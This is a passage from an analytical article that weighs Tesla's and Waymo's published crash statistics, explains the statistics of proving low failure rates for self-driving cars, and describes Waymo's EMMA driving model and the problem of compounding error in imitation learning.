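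These numbers put FSD at about eight times the distance of the average driver, and by November 2026 Tesla was advertising nine times fewer major collisions. Critics have attacked nearly every part of the comparison. Koopman (2025) concluded in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that Tesla's report supports no useful conclusions about the system's safety. In a letter that Markey's office published in June 2026, Senators Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to examine the claims.

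The most damaging objection is that Tesla counts crashes differently for its own cars and for the average driver. It counts its own crashes only if an airbag or similar device fires. For the average driver, it uses a federal sample of crashes in which at least one car had to be towed away, and many of those set off no airbag. An earlier version of the comparison claimed a factor of ten for FSD and Tesla's older Autopilot system together. When Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, redid it for Reuters with airbag crashes on both sides, the factor fell to about three. If the same correction applies to the newer figures, a factor of eight becomes a little under three.

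Tesla says on its website that it considered three federal databases and thinks the towing sample best matches its major collisions, because one of the others consists mostly of minor crashes and the other only of fatal ones. It admits that the assumptions could push the average either way. It doesn't explain why it uses every crash in the sample, although Reuters points out that the same data show which crashes involved airbag deployment. Tesla didn't respond to Reuters's detailed questions.

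Age also matters, because newer cars of every make have better safety equipment, and the average Tesla is about four years old while the average American car is almost 13. Tesla replies that the most direct comparison is between its own cars with FSD on and off, and that the national average only reinforces the conclusion. Koopman, one of the company's critics, also wants FSD compared with the same cars driven by hand. He found that on highways this comparison cut Tesla's advantage from a factor of 5.9 to 1.8.

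Even within Tesla's fleet, people use the system on easier roads. The dashboard breaks down the North American figures for January to October 2025 by road type. The human drivers in this table all drove cars with active safety features.

| Road | Share of FSD miles | Share of human miles | Major collisions per million miles, FSD | Same, human | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 63% | 46% | 0.118 | 0.213 | 45% |
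| Arterial roads | 11% | 10% | 0.144 | 0.459 | 69% |
| Urban collector roads | 22% | 33% | 0.383 | 0.760 | 50% |
| Local streets | 4% | 11% | 0.597 | 0.999 | 40% |
| All roads | 100% | 100% | 0.200 | 0.507 | 61% |

Across all roads, the human drivers crashed 2.5 times as often as FSD. If they had driven FSD's mix of roads and kept their own crash rate on each type, they would have had 0.394 major collisions per million miles, or twice the FSD rate. About a third of the apparent excess therefore comes from the difference in roads.

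The system may not account for the remaining factor of two either. Within each type of road, drivers can switch FSD off in fog or heavy traffic, and those miles then count as human driving. Koopman calls the miles left to FSD "easy miles". He also suspects that people who pay for FSD may be safer drivers than those who don't. Tesla concedes in the dashboard that it cannot control for weather, traffic, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and that its results are associations that do not establish a cause. The FSD figures also cover only cars with Tesla's Hardware 4 computer, while the human figures appear to include older Teslas.

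Another dispute is over how to count crashes just after a takeover. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before it. The company says this allows for the time a driver needs to recognise a hazard and take control. NHTSA requires carmakers to report a crash if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it, and Koopman argues that a surprised driver can need much more than five seconds. The choice of window directly affects the measured miss rate. If FSD steers into danger and the driver takes over but crashes eight seconds later, the driver has failed to correct a software failure, yet Tesla's rule presumably attributes the crash to human driving. A 30-second window would include that crash, but it also includes crashes that had nothing to do with the system.

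Federal reports give a rough check on how much the window matters. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of Tesla, Motorhead (2026) counts 950 crashes in which airbags deployed in the company's driver-assistance reports for January to September 2026. Drive Tesla Canada puts FSD use early in the year at more than 20 million miles a day. If use continued at that pace and all of it was in the United States, there was one such crash per 5.7 million miles. This is close to Tesla's own figure, even though the federal count uses the longer window and includes Autopilot. The five-second rule therefore probably leaves out fewer airbag crashes than the critics suspect.

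But both counts come from Tesla, so neither includes crashes the company never learned of. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes in which Tesla said it had received no data because the car was too badly damaged. Outsiders can't check the rest in detail because Tesla asks NHTSA to withhold the description of each crash and, as Senator Markey's office notes, carmakers don't have to report how many miles their systems drive.

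The trend in safety is also disputed. The newsletter Motorhead reports that city driving rose from 36% to 42% of FSD miles between Tesla's reports of November 2025 and October 2026, and that airbag crashes off the highway nearly tripled in a year. It takes this as a sign that the system has become less safe. But a fleet that shifts from highways to cities can crash more often per mile even if it improves on every type of road, so judging the trend requires crash rates for each type of road.

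A second, much smaller record comes from Europe, where the first country allowed the system in April 2026. Alvarez (2026) reports in *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* that by 24 August, customers in five countries had driven 102 million kilometres with FSD and had 12 crashes. People driving Teslas by hand with active safety features had 627 crashes in 1,296 million kilometres, or 4.1 times as many per kilometre. Alvarez adds that Reuters verified the counts.

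The same adjustment for roads lowers the factor from 4.1 to 3.4. At their usual crash rates on highways and other roads, human drivers would have had about 40 crashes over the distance in which FSD had 12. With so few crashes, the true factor could be anywhere between about two and six. A month earlier, after six crashes in 65 million kilometres, Tesla had advertised a factor of 5.2.

On this evidence, a Tesla with FSD on and a human supervising probably has fewer serious crashes per mile than a Tesla driven by hand on the same type of road, perhaps half as many. Tesla's published data don't show how much of the difference comes from the software and how much comes from drivers switching it off when the road gets difficult.

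### What the crash rate leaves unknown

Even a perfectly measured crash rate would not tell anyone how good the software is on its own. The formula has two unknowns on one side, and the crash rate fixes only their product. Suppose for simplicity that every major collision with FSD began with a software failure that the driver missed. At one collision per 5.5 million miles, the software alone would have had one

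- every 550,000 miles if drivers miss 10% of its failures,
- every 55,000 miles if they miss 1%, and
- every 5,500 miles if they miss 0.1%.

The first of these would be close to Tesla's estimate for the average American driver, and the last would be more than a hundred times worse. All three fit the same crash record. Other road users cause many of the collisions, so the software may fail less often than this in every case.

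In July 2026, a Tesla turning left at 20 mph in Upper Marlboro, Maryland, failed to yield to an oncoming motorcycle, and three people died. Tesla confirmed to NHTSA that a driver-assistance system was engaged (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla's record month*). Because Tesla withheld the description of the crash, the public can't tell whether the software began the turn or the driver overrode it, or whether there was time to stop.

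Between 2024 and 2025, FSD's rate of major collisions on urban collector roads fell by 43%, more than chance would explain. It fell by similar amounts on arterial roads and local streets, but the numbers there are too small to rule out chance. Tesla also says drivers were taking over less often. If so, their growing trust did not cancel out the software's improvement on these roads, whereas it does in the invented table. On highways, where the system has long performed best and drivers have the least to do, the rate rose by 17%, which could easily be chance. That rise is compatible with Bainbridge's irony but doesn't demonstrate it.

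To separate the two unknowns, someone has to count the failures that drivers caught. Interventions are the obvious place to look, though a driver may take over out of impatience or nerves, or to choose a different lane. Let *I* be the number of interventions per mile, *s* the share of them that prevented a crash, and *C* the rate of crashes that the software caused. Then

*F* = *sI* + *C* and *m* = *C* / (*sI* + *C*)

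Suppose drivers intervene every 500 miles and the software causes one crash per 5 million miles. If 1% of the interventions prevented a crash, the software fails about once per 50,000 miles and drivers miss 1% of its failures. If only 0.1% did, the software fails about once per 450,000 miles and drivers miss 9% of its failures. Both cases have the same number of interventions, so estimating either rate requires judging which interventions were necessary.

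Waymo has estimated how many collisions its human operators prevented by simulating what would have happened if they had not stepped in. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), by Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, covers 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, nearly all with a trained operator at the wheel. The cars had 18 collisions or minor contacts, and the simulations added 29 that the operators had averted. A crash record alone would have left out more than half of these events. Other road users' mistakes played a part in nearly all 47, so 18 out of 47 is not the share of software failures that operators failed to catch.

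Tesla has published something similar for test drives, though without the simulations. Its trained drivers repeatedly drove fixed routes through six European cities between June and November 2025, and Tesla scored each junction, crossing or sign as a separate test. The software failed a test if the driver had to take over to keep the car safe or legal.

| Scenario | Tests | Failed | One failure in |
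|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 2,707 | 191 | 14 |
| Traffic light | 34,024 | 846 | 40 |
| Roundabout | 6,974 | 74 | 94 |
| Intersection | 73,230 | 572 | 128 |
| Crosswalk | 47,474 | 161 | 295 |
| Yielding at a cycle lane | 7,108 | 10 | 711 |
| Bus stop | 18,749 | 8 | 2,344 |

Across all 24 kinds of scenario, the software failed 2,267 of about 233,000 tests, or roughly one in a hundred. The routes and runs Tesla lists total about 14,200 miles, so the software failed about one test every six miles. Tesla nonetheless reports no safety-critical events over those miles.

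Both results can be true because a trained driver was there to take over. Most of the failures would probably not have led to a crash. For example, a car that creeps past a stop sign on an empty street breaks the law but hits nobody. One takeover may also count as two failures, one for a junction and one for its traffic light, and Tesla chose routes with many difficult situations. So safety-relevant failures were far rarer than one every six miles, but the absence of safety-critical events doesn't show that the software could have driven the routes alone.

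Tesla publishes no comparable count for customers' cars. A former employee told Reuters that two large screens in a Tesla office in Utah showed the miles between interventions, and that the figure went "up and down like the stock market". Others described recordings in which drivers took over at the last second because FSD had not recognised pedestrians in crosswalks. Reuters did not see the videos, and staff who review problem clips see an unrepresentative sample. But each takeover they described was a software failure that a driver corrected, and none appears in the figure for miles per major collision. Tesla's driverless robotaxis provide more direct evidence about the software. Motorhead counted 24 reported crashes through September 2026, though over far fewer miles.

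Tesla argues that regulators should not judge FSD by its driving alone. On the dashboard, it attributes the system's safety to the combination of the software, driver monitoring and the driver's ability to take over, and says that safety does not depend on "flawless performance". That is a fair defence of a driver-assistance product, and Dolgov's argument relies on the same premise without stating it. The crash record of FSD (Supervised) therefore cannot serve as evidence for removing the driver unless Tesla also shows how many failures drivers caught.

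## How many miles it takes to prove a low failure rate

Before a company removes the driver, it needs to know how often the software fails when nobody corrects it. If the software fails every few hundred miles, the company can measure the rate well by driving and counting failures. But software that fails once per million miles will complete most test drives without failing, so the company has to work out how much a clean record proves.

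### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the software fails *F* times per mile on average, the rate stays constant, and one failure doesn't make another more likely. The number of failures in *N* miles then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of rare, independent events:

P(*k* failures) = e^(−*FN*) × (*FN*)^*k* / *k*!

For *k* = 0, this gives the chance of a clean record, e^(−*FN*). A car that fails once per million miles has a 90% chance of driving 100,000 miles without a failure, so a clean record of that length is very weak evidence about the car's failure rate.

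The useful calculation runs the other way. It looks for the failure rate at which a clean record would have been only 5% likely:

e^(−*FN*) = 0.05, so *FN* = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and *F* ≈ 3/*N*

After *N* miles without a failure, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*N* per mile. Showing that the rate is below one failure per million miles therefore takes three million miles without a failure.

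The 95% confidence level means that a car whose failure rate is above the limit would pass the test at most one time in 20. It is not the probability that a particular car is safe, which also depends on what people knew about the car before the test.

Each further nine requires exactly ten times as many miles of driving to prove. This holds regardless of how much engineering work a nine takes, which Dolgov and Karpathy may disagree about.

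A test can also allow some failures, if it is longer.

| Failures allowed | Miles needed to show a rate below one per million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3 million |
| 5 | 10.5 million |
| 10 | 17.0 million |

Even a good car can easily fail the shortest test, which requires driving three million miles without a failure. A car whose true failure rate is exactly at the limit of one per million miles has only a 5% chance of passing. For an 80% chance, its failure rate must be about 13 times lower than the limit, so a company needs about one more nine of reliability than it claims to be fairly sure of proving the claim.

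The calculation also assumes that the test miles resemble the miles the car will drive later. Three million miles in dry suburbs prove little about the car's failure rate in a snowy city. And if one storm causes ten failures in an evening, those failures are not independent, so the record provides less evidence than the same number of miles with independent failures.

### The RAND study

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars and became the standard reference on the subject. Kalra and Paddock asked three questions about each of three 2013 benchmarks for human drivers, and answered them all at 95% confidence.

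| How many miles must the cars drive to | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| show, without a single failure, that their rate is no higher than this? | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| measure a rate of this size to within 20%? | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| show that their rate is lower, if it is really 20% lower? | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

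The figure in the first row comes from treating each mile as a separate trial that the car passes or fails. For rates this low, that gives the same answer as the Poisson formula. The figure in the second row is much larger because measuring a rate requires actual events. To know the death rate to within 20%, a company would have to observe (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, deaths.

The third row is the largest because a 20% improvement is hard to tell from luck. If a fleet really were 20% safer, five billion miles of driving would give only a 50% chance of proving it. Eleven billion miles would raise the chance to 80%.

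Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had 55 cars at the time and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Kalra and Paddock imagined a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph. That fleet would need 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive the 11 billion. They concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe before release by test driving alone, and would also need methods such as simulation and tests of particular scenarios.

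Waymo now drives roughly ten times as far in a year as that imaginary fleet. At four million miles a week, it covers 275 million miles in about 16 months, but 11 billion miles would take more than 50 years.

The 11-billion-mile figure is for cars that are only 20% safer than people, and a larger difference takes far fewer miles to prove. Two or fewer deaths in 580 million miles would prove a rate below the human one, and a fleet with 80% fewer deaths than human drivers would have a better than 80% chance of that result. The study's longest distances therefore apply to cars that are about as safe as people, while a large commercial fleet can drive the distance needed for much safer cars.

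### Proving one rare scenario

In the running example, a pedestrian steps out from behind a bus once every 10,000 miles, and this scenario is allotted 1% of a total budget of one failure per million miles. Without a driver, the software may fail in at most 1 of 10,000 encounters. The zero-failure bound applies to encounters as well as miles, so showing that the software meets this limit takes 30,000 encounters without a failure. At one encounter per 10,000 miles, that requires 300 million miles of driving.

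A supervising driver shortens the test as much as they relax the requirement.

| Who backs up the software | Failures allowed | Clean encounters needed | Road miles | Time for 100 cars driving nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 300 million | 14 years |
| A driver who misses half the failures | 1 in 5,000 | 15,000 | 150 million | 7 years |
| A driver who misses 1% of them | 1 in 100 | 300 | 3 million | 7 weeks |

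Two extra nines lengthen a seven-week test to 14 years. A company can run the shorter test while developing a product, but the longer one would outlast the product. Engineers would also change the software many times during the test, and it is unclear how much the miles driven on old versions would count toward the new one. Road testing can therefore be enough for a driver-assistance system but not for the same company's driverless car.

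The middle row shows a limit to this conclusion. If the pedestrian appears so suddenly that the driver misses half of the system's failures, a driver-assistance company still needs 150 million miles for its proof, half as many as a robotaxi company.

The number of test miles a scenario requires depends only on its share of the failure budget. With *e* encounters per mile and a permitted failure chance of *q* per encounter, the test needs 3/*q* encounters, which takes 3/(*eq*) miles, and *eq* is the scenario's share of the budget. Any scenario with a 1% share therefore takes 300 million miles, whether it comes up every day or once in a driver's lifetime. The same drive can test every scenario at once, so the distances don't need to be added together.

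Three million miles without a failure show that the software meets its total failure budget, but 300 million are needed to test it adequately on pedestrians stepping out from behind buses. The car encounters this only about 300 times in three million miles. It could still be failing in 1 of 100 such encounters, which would use up the entire budget on a failure that can kill. If the company then moved to a city where pedestrians step out from behind buses ten times as often, this scenario alone would cause ten times as many failures as the budget allows.

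Instead of waiting for pedestrians to appear by chance, testers can stage the scene on a test track with a dummy, or simulate it. They then have to show that the software behaves the same way in these tests as it does on the road.

### Ways to shorten the test

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviews ten ways to reduce the driving needed to prove a low failure rate. "Residual risk" is the risk that remains after engineers have taken safety measures. The researchers worked at the Technical University of Darmstadt in cooperation with the car-parts supplier Continental, which also funded the research. The review starts from ISO 21448, an international standard that covers hazards that arise even though nothing in the car has broken and contains the same zero-failure formula.

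The first method takes into account that many failures do no harm. Automatic emergency braking, for example, sometimes brakes when there is no hazard. This injures someone only if another car is close behind, its driver can't stop in time, and the collision is hard enough. The acceptable rate of false braking is therefore the acceptable rate of injuries divided by the product of the probabilities of these three conditions. If they were 10%, 10% and 50%, only 1 false braking in 200 would cause an injury, and the test could be 200 times shorter.

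The calculation uses the supervising driver's miss rate in the same way, as the probability that nobody brings the situation under control. But Betschinske and colleagues warn that such probabilities may depend on the system under test. A miss rate measured with older software that failed more often may be too low for a new version if its driver has stopped expecting failures. The company would then stop testing too early.

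The second method separately estimates how often a situation arises and how often the software fails in it, as in the bus example. A company could count pedestrians in recordings from its older cars and use other data to measure how often the software fails around them. If each estimate has 97.5% confidence, each has up to a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so the combined result has at least 95% confidence.

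Redundancy could reduce the required testing the most. If a car has two independent systems for detecting pedestrians and each misses 1 in 10,000, both miss the same pedestrian once in 100 million encounters. Engineers could then test each system over 30,000 encounters instead of testing the pair over 300 million. But if heavy rain blinds both at once, their miss rates can't simply be multiplied. Proving independence requires detailed knowledge of the system, and a single neural network that combines all the sensors may have no separate systems to test.

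If a car has a failure during a test planned to allow none, it has failed the test, and the company has to begin a new one after making any necessary changes. Betschinske and colleagues explain that continuing the original test until the record looks good again would give an unsafe car extra chances to pass.

They found that every method had gaps or other serious shortcomings and that none could fully replace road testing, though they acknowledge that their ratings are subjective. They also find it odd that a draft international standard, ISO/TS 5083, suggests Level 3 cars need about as much road testing as current Level 2 cars. The usual calculation would give a far longer distance, too long to be feasible. The draft's suggestion makes sense only if most of the proof for Level 3 comes from evidence other than road testing.

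A more basic objection to the RAND calculation is that it treats the car as a black box, with nothing known about it except its mileage. In a mailing-list discussion titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, someone who co-wrote a follow-up study argues that this is unrealistic, because nobody would develop such a vehicle without taking many precautions first. The follow-up study is about how much the driving adds to the confidence people already had.

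Suppose a car causes either one death per 100 million miles or one per 10 million, and it has driven 30 million miles without a death. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives these results:

| Confidence in the better rate before the drive | Confidence after it |
|---|---|
| 90% | 99.3% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 10% | 62% |

Test miles that barely persuade a sceptic can leave an engineer with good earlier evidence almost certain that the failure rate is low. A careful company therefore needs to drive fewer miles, but the dispute is then about how good its earlier evidence is. The co-author agrees that strong claims remain hard to prove.

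### Waymo's driverless record

Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles by the end of June 2026, over several years and with many versions of its software. That is a little less than the 300 million miles without a failure needed to prove a low failure rate in just one scenario, the pedestrian behind the bus.

The record is long enough, though, to compare Waymo with human drivers on more common events. The company publishes its crash rates and how many fewer crashes it had than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Readers can estimate the number of crashes from these figures, then use that number to calculate the interval.

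| Outcome | Crashes expected with human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

Waymo's cars have about 6.2 nines per mile for injury crashes, compared with 5.4 for human drivers. For serious-injury crashes, they have about 8.0, compared with 6.7. Waymo's 8.0 is much less certain because it is based on only three crashes, so the true rate could be anywhere from one crash per 31 million miles to one per 440 million.

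The count of three could also easily change. Waymo classifies a crash as serious based on the police report, and lists the severity as unknown if it can't get the report in time. If a few missing reports turned out to describe serious crashes, the count could double. But even eight serious crashes would be 86% fewer than expected, so it's fairly safe to conclude that Waymo's cars seriously injure fewer people than human drivers do.

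Waymo's record is too short to establish whether its cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. The company includes deaths in the last row and says it has not driven far enough to report them separately. Even with no deaths in 271.3 million miles, the zero-failure bound would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is the national death rate for 2025. That would only just rule out a death rate above the national average, and the human rate on the streets Waymo uses may be different.

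The types of crash show where the software does best. These are the crashes in which somebody reported an injury:

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |

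Rear-end collisions make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, and in many of them the other driver probably ran into the Waymo. If so, the software causes injuries less often than the total suggests. Waymo's cars had seven pedestrian crashes in 271.3 million miles, or one per 39 million, across all kinds of encounters with pedestrians. That count can't show whether failures involving pedestrians who step out from behind a bus stay within a limit of one per 100 million miles.

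Waymo did this analysis itself, which is a reason for caution, but outsiders can check much of it. The mileage figures come only from Waymo, but the crash data come from reports that federal rules require every operator of automated vehicles to file with NHTSA. Waymo lists which reports it used, and peer-reviewed journals have published the method.

The comparison covers only surface streets, because Waymo has driven too little on freeways. None of its five areas gets much snow, and Waymo can't adjust for the time of day, although human drivers crash more often late at night. Its cars are also newer than average, but an insurance study of 25 million miles found that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars overall and 90% fewer than recent models. Waymo worked on that research with the insurer Swiss Re, so the study isn't independent either.

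The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined the federal reports for July 2021 to December 2024. Companies often file several reports for the same incident, so the researchers reduced 1,692 reports on Level 4 vehicles from all companies to 977 incidents. They then removed about a quarter of these, including those that happened on private property or with a human driving.

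They judged from the remaining descriptions whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, and answered yes or maybe for only 22%. By this standard, Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68% less often than human drivers in the same areas and years. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles.

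The reduction is smaller than Waymo's 82%, but the institute also counted crashes in which nobody was hurt. It found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, while other vehicles ran into them from behind 40% less often. This supports the view that most of Waymo's remaining crashes begin with somebody else's mistake.

### Tesla's driverless record

Miles driven with Tesla's FSD (Supervised) don't count toward this proof, because drivers may have corrected the software's failures. Tesla's relevant record began on 22 January 2026, when it started running robotaxis without a safety monitor, and is much shorter than Waymo's.

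Tesla's AI chief said on the company's July earnings call that its unsupervised robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Even if a notable incident means any crash with an injury, the zero-failure bound on the injury-crash rate is only one per 127,000 miles. Human drivers in Waymo's areas have one injury crash per 265,000 miles, so Tesla's record was compatible with cars that injure people twice as often as human drivers. An average human driver would have had about a one in four chance of covering the same distance without an injury crash.

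Motorhead counted three driverless Tesla crashes a month in the federal reports for May, June and July, so at least six happened before the call. Tesla evidently did not consider them notable.

The fleet then grew quickly. Tencent Technology's *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”* (2026), a Chinese-language report on Tesla's third-quarter results, puts its total distance at nearly 3.2 million kilometres, or two million miles, by the end of September. Motorhead counts nine crashes in August and six in September, bringing the total to 24, or one per 83,000 miles.

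The robotaxis' crash rate seems to have fallen, although Motorhead presents the rising number of crashes as a sign that they are becoming less safe. They had between six and nine crashes in the first 380,000 miles, or one per 42,000 to 63,000 miles, and 15 to 18 in the next 1.6 million, or about one per 100,000. There were too few crashes to show that the software improved.

Tesla's 12 crashes per million miles is hard to compare with the human rate. Human drivers in the insurance institute's study had 4.06, but that figure includes only crashes reported to the police. Tesla's comparable rate would be about 2.6 if 22% of its crashes were serious enough to report to the police, as in the institute's sample, and 12, or about three times the human rate, if all of them were. The true figure may be towards the upper end, because NHTSA raised its reporting threshold in June 2025 and companies no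 longer have to report many of the slightest contacts.

Injury crashes allow a better comparison. Motorhead mentions one driverless crash with an injury that required hospital treatment. If it was the only one, Tesla had one injury crash in two million miles, while human drivers in Waymo's areas would have had seven or eight over the same distance. Using the multiplier for one failure, Tesla's rate is below 2.4 per million miles with 95% confidence, compared with 3.77 for the human drivers. That would contradict the newsletter's headline that the robotaxis are less safe than humans. But the human rate is for the streets Waymo uses, not Tesla's, and two or three more injury crashes would make the difference statistically insignificant.

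The newsletter Motorhead found five Tesla robotaxi crashes that happened while a person was driving the car remotely, three of them since January. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue before the remote operator took over. In two of the five reports, according to Motorhead, Tesla left the remote operator out of the field for who was driving, so only the written description shows that one was involved. Motorhead found no remote-driving crashes in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes a report on a Model Y that is formally classified as a remote operator collision.

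These crashes count toward the risk of the whole service, which is the risk that pedestrians and other drivers face. They happened because the software could not continue by itself, but they were not failures to react to a hazard, so they don't belong in a rate of the software's own safety-relevant failures. Leaving out the three recent ones would change Tesla's crash rate only slightly.

Tesla's record is still too short to show that its cars have fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. Human drivers in Waymo's areas have one such crash per 4.8 million miles, so Tesla would need about 14 million miles without one, or about 23 million if the hospital case counts as serious. Tencent Technology reports that the mileage was growing by at least 10% a week. At that pace the fleet would pass 14 million miles around the end of February 2027.

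## What a learned driving model needs before it can drive without a supervisor

Dolgov gave EMMA as an example of a basic learned driving model, perhaps good enough for driver assistance but not for full autonomy. Waymo has published how the model works and where it falls short.

### Turning a vision-language model into a driver

*EMMA* (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trains a small version of Google's vision-language model Gemini to write paths for a car.

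1. Engineers cut recordings of real driving into short scenarios and pick one moment from each.
2. The model receives the camera images from all around the car, a route instruction such as "turn left", and the car's last few positions as coordinates in metres.
3. It writes the car's positions for the next few seconds in the same notation. One published answer begins "0.83, 0.01 and 1.72, 0.01". This puts the car 83 centimetres ahead and one centimetre to the side after a fifth of a second, and 1.72 metres ahead after two-fifths.
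4. Training adjusts the network so that it gives a higher probability to the positions the car really reached.
5. In a moving car, other software would convert the path into steering, acceleration and braking, and the model would write a new path as new images arrived.

The fourth step needs no human labels because each recording already shows where the car went next. EMMA also does not use lidar, radar or detailed maps.

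Hwang and colleagues improved the model's planning by 6.7% by having it reason in writing before it produced a path. It described the scene, listed the objects that mattered and what they were doing, and chose a manoeuvre such as "keep speed, then brake". Most of the gain came from naming the objects and the manoeuvre, and describing the weather and the road added nothing.

On a Waymo benchmark, the best version of EMMA produced paths that were 0.54 metres from the recorded ones at the five-second mark, compared with 0.63 metres for one earlier Waymo model and 0.70 metres for another, MotionLM. MotionLM had the advantage of object positions derived from lidar and a hand-prepared road map. EMMA was still improving with more data when Hwang and colleagues had used all 24 million of their training examples.

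The EMMA paper acknowledges the model's limits. EMMA processes at most four video frames, so it has almost no memory. A version tuned for speed produced three paths a second, which means a car going 25 mph travels nearly four metres between paths. The model can list the objects it detects and explain its decision, but nothing guarantees that the list or the explanation agrees with the path. In one published failure, it failed to detect a distant oncoming car for one frame while planning to move left.

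Waymo has since made this kind of model one part of a larger system. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a fast network that combines camera, lidar and radar data, and a slower vision-language model, trained with Gemini, that interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle ahead is on fire, for example, the slower model can signal that the car should turn round, even if the lane beside the fire is clear. A decoder uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and to generate the car's path. The full models are too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller ones to reproduce their behaviour. In August 2026, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* stated that vision-language models are too slow for real-time control and too weak at spatial reasoning to drive on their own.

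### How small errors carry the car off course

Better hardware may improve speed and memory, but it doesn't fix a weakness of learning by imitation. Human drivers mostly stay near the middle of the lane, so their recordings contain few examples of a car with two wheels over the line. If the model steers slightly too far to the right, the next image is a little less familiar, which makes the model's next decision a little less reliable. The car can then drift further into situations that the model has no examples of.

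Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell found a limit on how bad this can get. Suppose the model makes a mistake with probability *ε* per step in the situations that the human expert encountered. Over *T* steps, its mistakes add at most

*T*²*ε*

to the expert's cost, if each bad step costs at most one unit. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that in some tasks the cost really does grow with the square of the number of steps.

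*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains intuitively why a model's total error can grow with the square of the drive's length. On a longer drive, the model is more likely to make a first error, and it has more steps left afterwards in which to make others. A model that makes ten decisions a second and errs in one of 100,000 would make an error about every 2.8 hours on average.

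| Length of drive | Decisions | Expected bad decisions if the model recovers at once | If it never recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 100 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| 100 seconds | 1,000 | 0.01 | 5 |
| 17 minutes | 10,000 | 0.1 | 484 |

A drive ten times as long has ten times as many bad decisions if the model recovers from its mistakes, but about a hundred times as many if it doesn't. Real driving models fall between these two cases, because a model that has drifted by 20 centimetres can usually steer back.

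More recordings of good driving don't necessarily help. Ross and colleagues trained a simple program to steer in a racing game whose track floats in space. Trained only on a human player's laps, the program kept falling off no matter how many laps were added, because the laps were nearly all alike. The researchers then let the program drive, recorded how the human would have steered from each position it reached, and retrained it on all the data. After 15 rounds it no longer fell off. In theory, this kind of training makes the total error grow in proportion to *T*, as long as the expert could recover from each mistake within a few steps.

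In driver assistance, the supervising driver makes the recovery that the model can't. A takeover returns the car to a position familiar to the model, so errors start building up again from zero, and the recording shows engineers what the model should have done. Drift is also slow, and drivers catch slow failures most reliably. This is probably the best technical reason to think imitation could be enough with a driver in the car.

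*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps when a model imitates continuous actions such as steering. This can happen even in a system that naturally settles down after a disturbance, if the model is a smooth function that always gives the same answer to the same input. The paper notes that errors build up mildly, or not at all, when a model chooses among separate options, such as words, and learns with a suitable training objective.

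In the same research's simulations, models that sampled from several possible actions did better, and carrying out four or eight actions before taking a new observation helped further. Sufficiently varied demonstrations also limit compounding error. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both varied demonstrations and carrying out several actions at a time. EMMA writes its paths as text and can sample up to 24 of them before choosing one, so the exponential result may not apply to it. Compounding error is a serious risk for a model that learns by imitation, but it does not prove that such a model must fail.

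### Rare events and misleading scores

Imitation also depends on examples, and driving recordings contain very few examples of rare situations. Waymo's 24 million scenarios for EMMA add up to about 203,000 hours of driving, or four million miles at 20 mph. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a bus once every 10,000 miles, as in the running example, the recordings contain about 400 such moments. The engineers took only one training example from each 30-second scenario, so they would have left out many of these moments. A situation that comes up once in 100 million miles probably doesn't appear at all.

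In his slides *Foundation models For autonomous driving*, Waymo engineer Vincent Vanhoucke lists rare situations such as falling skateboarders, toddlers in the road and a barbecue grill dropping off a truck. General models have an advantage here. Gemini, for example, learned about toddlers and grills from the internet rather than from driving. But it still has to use that knowledge to choose the right path within a second or so.

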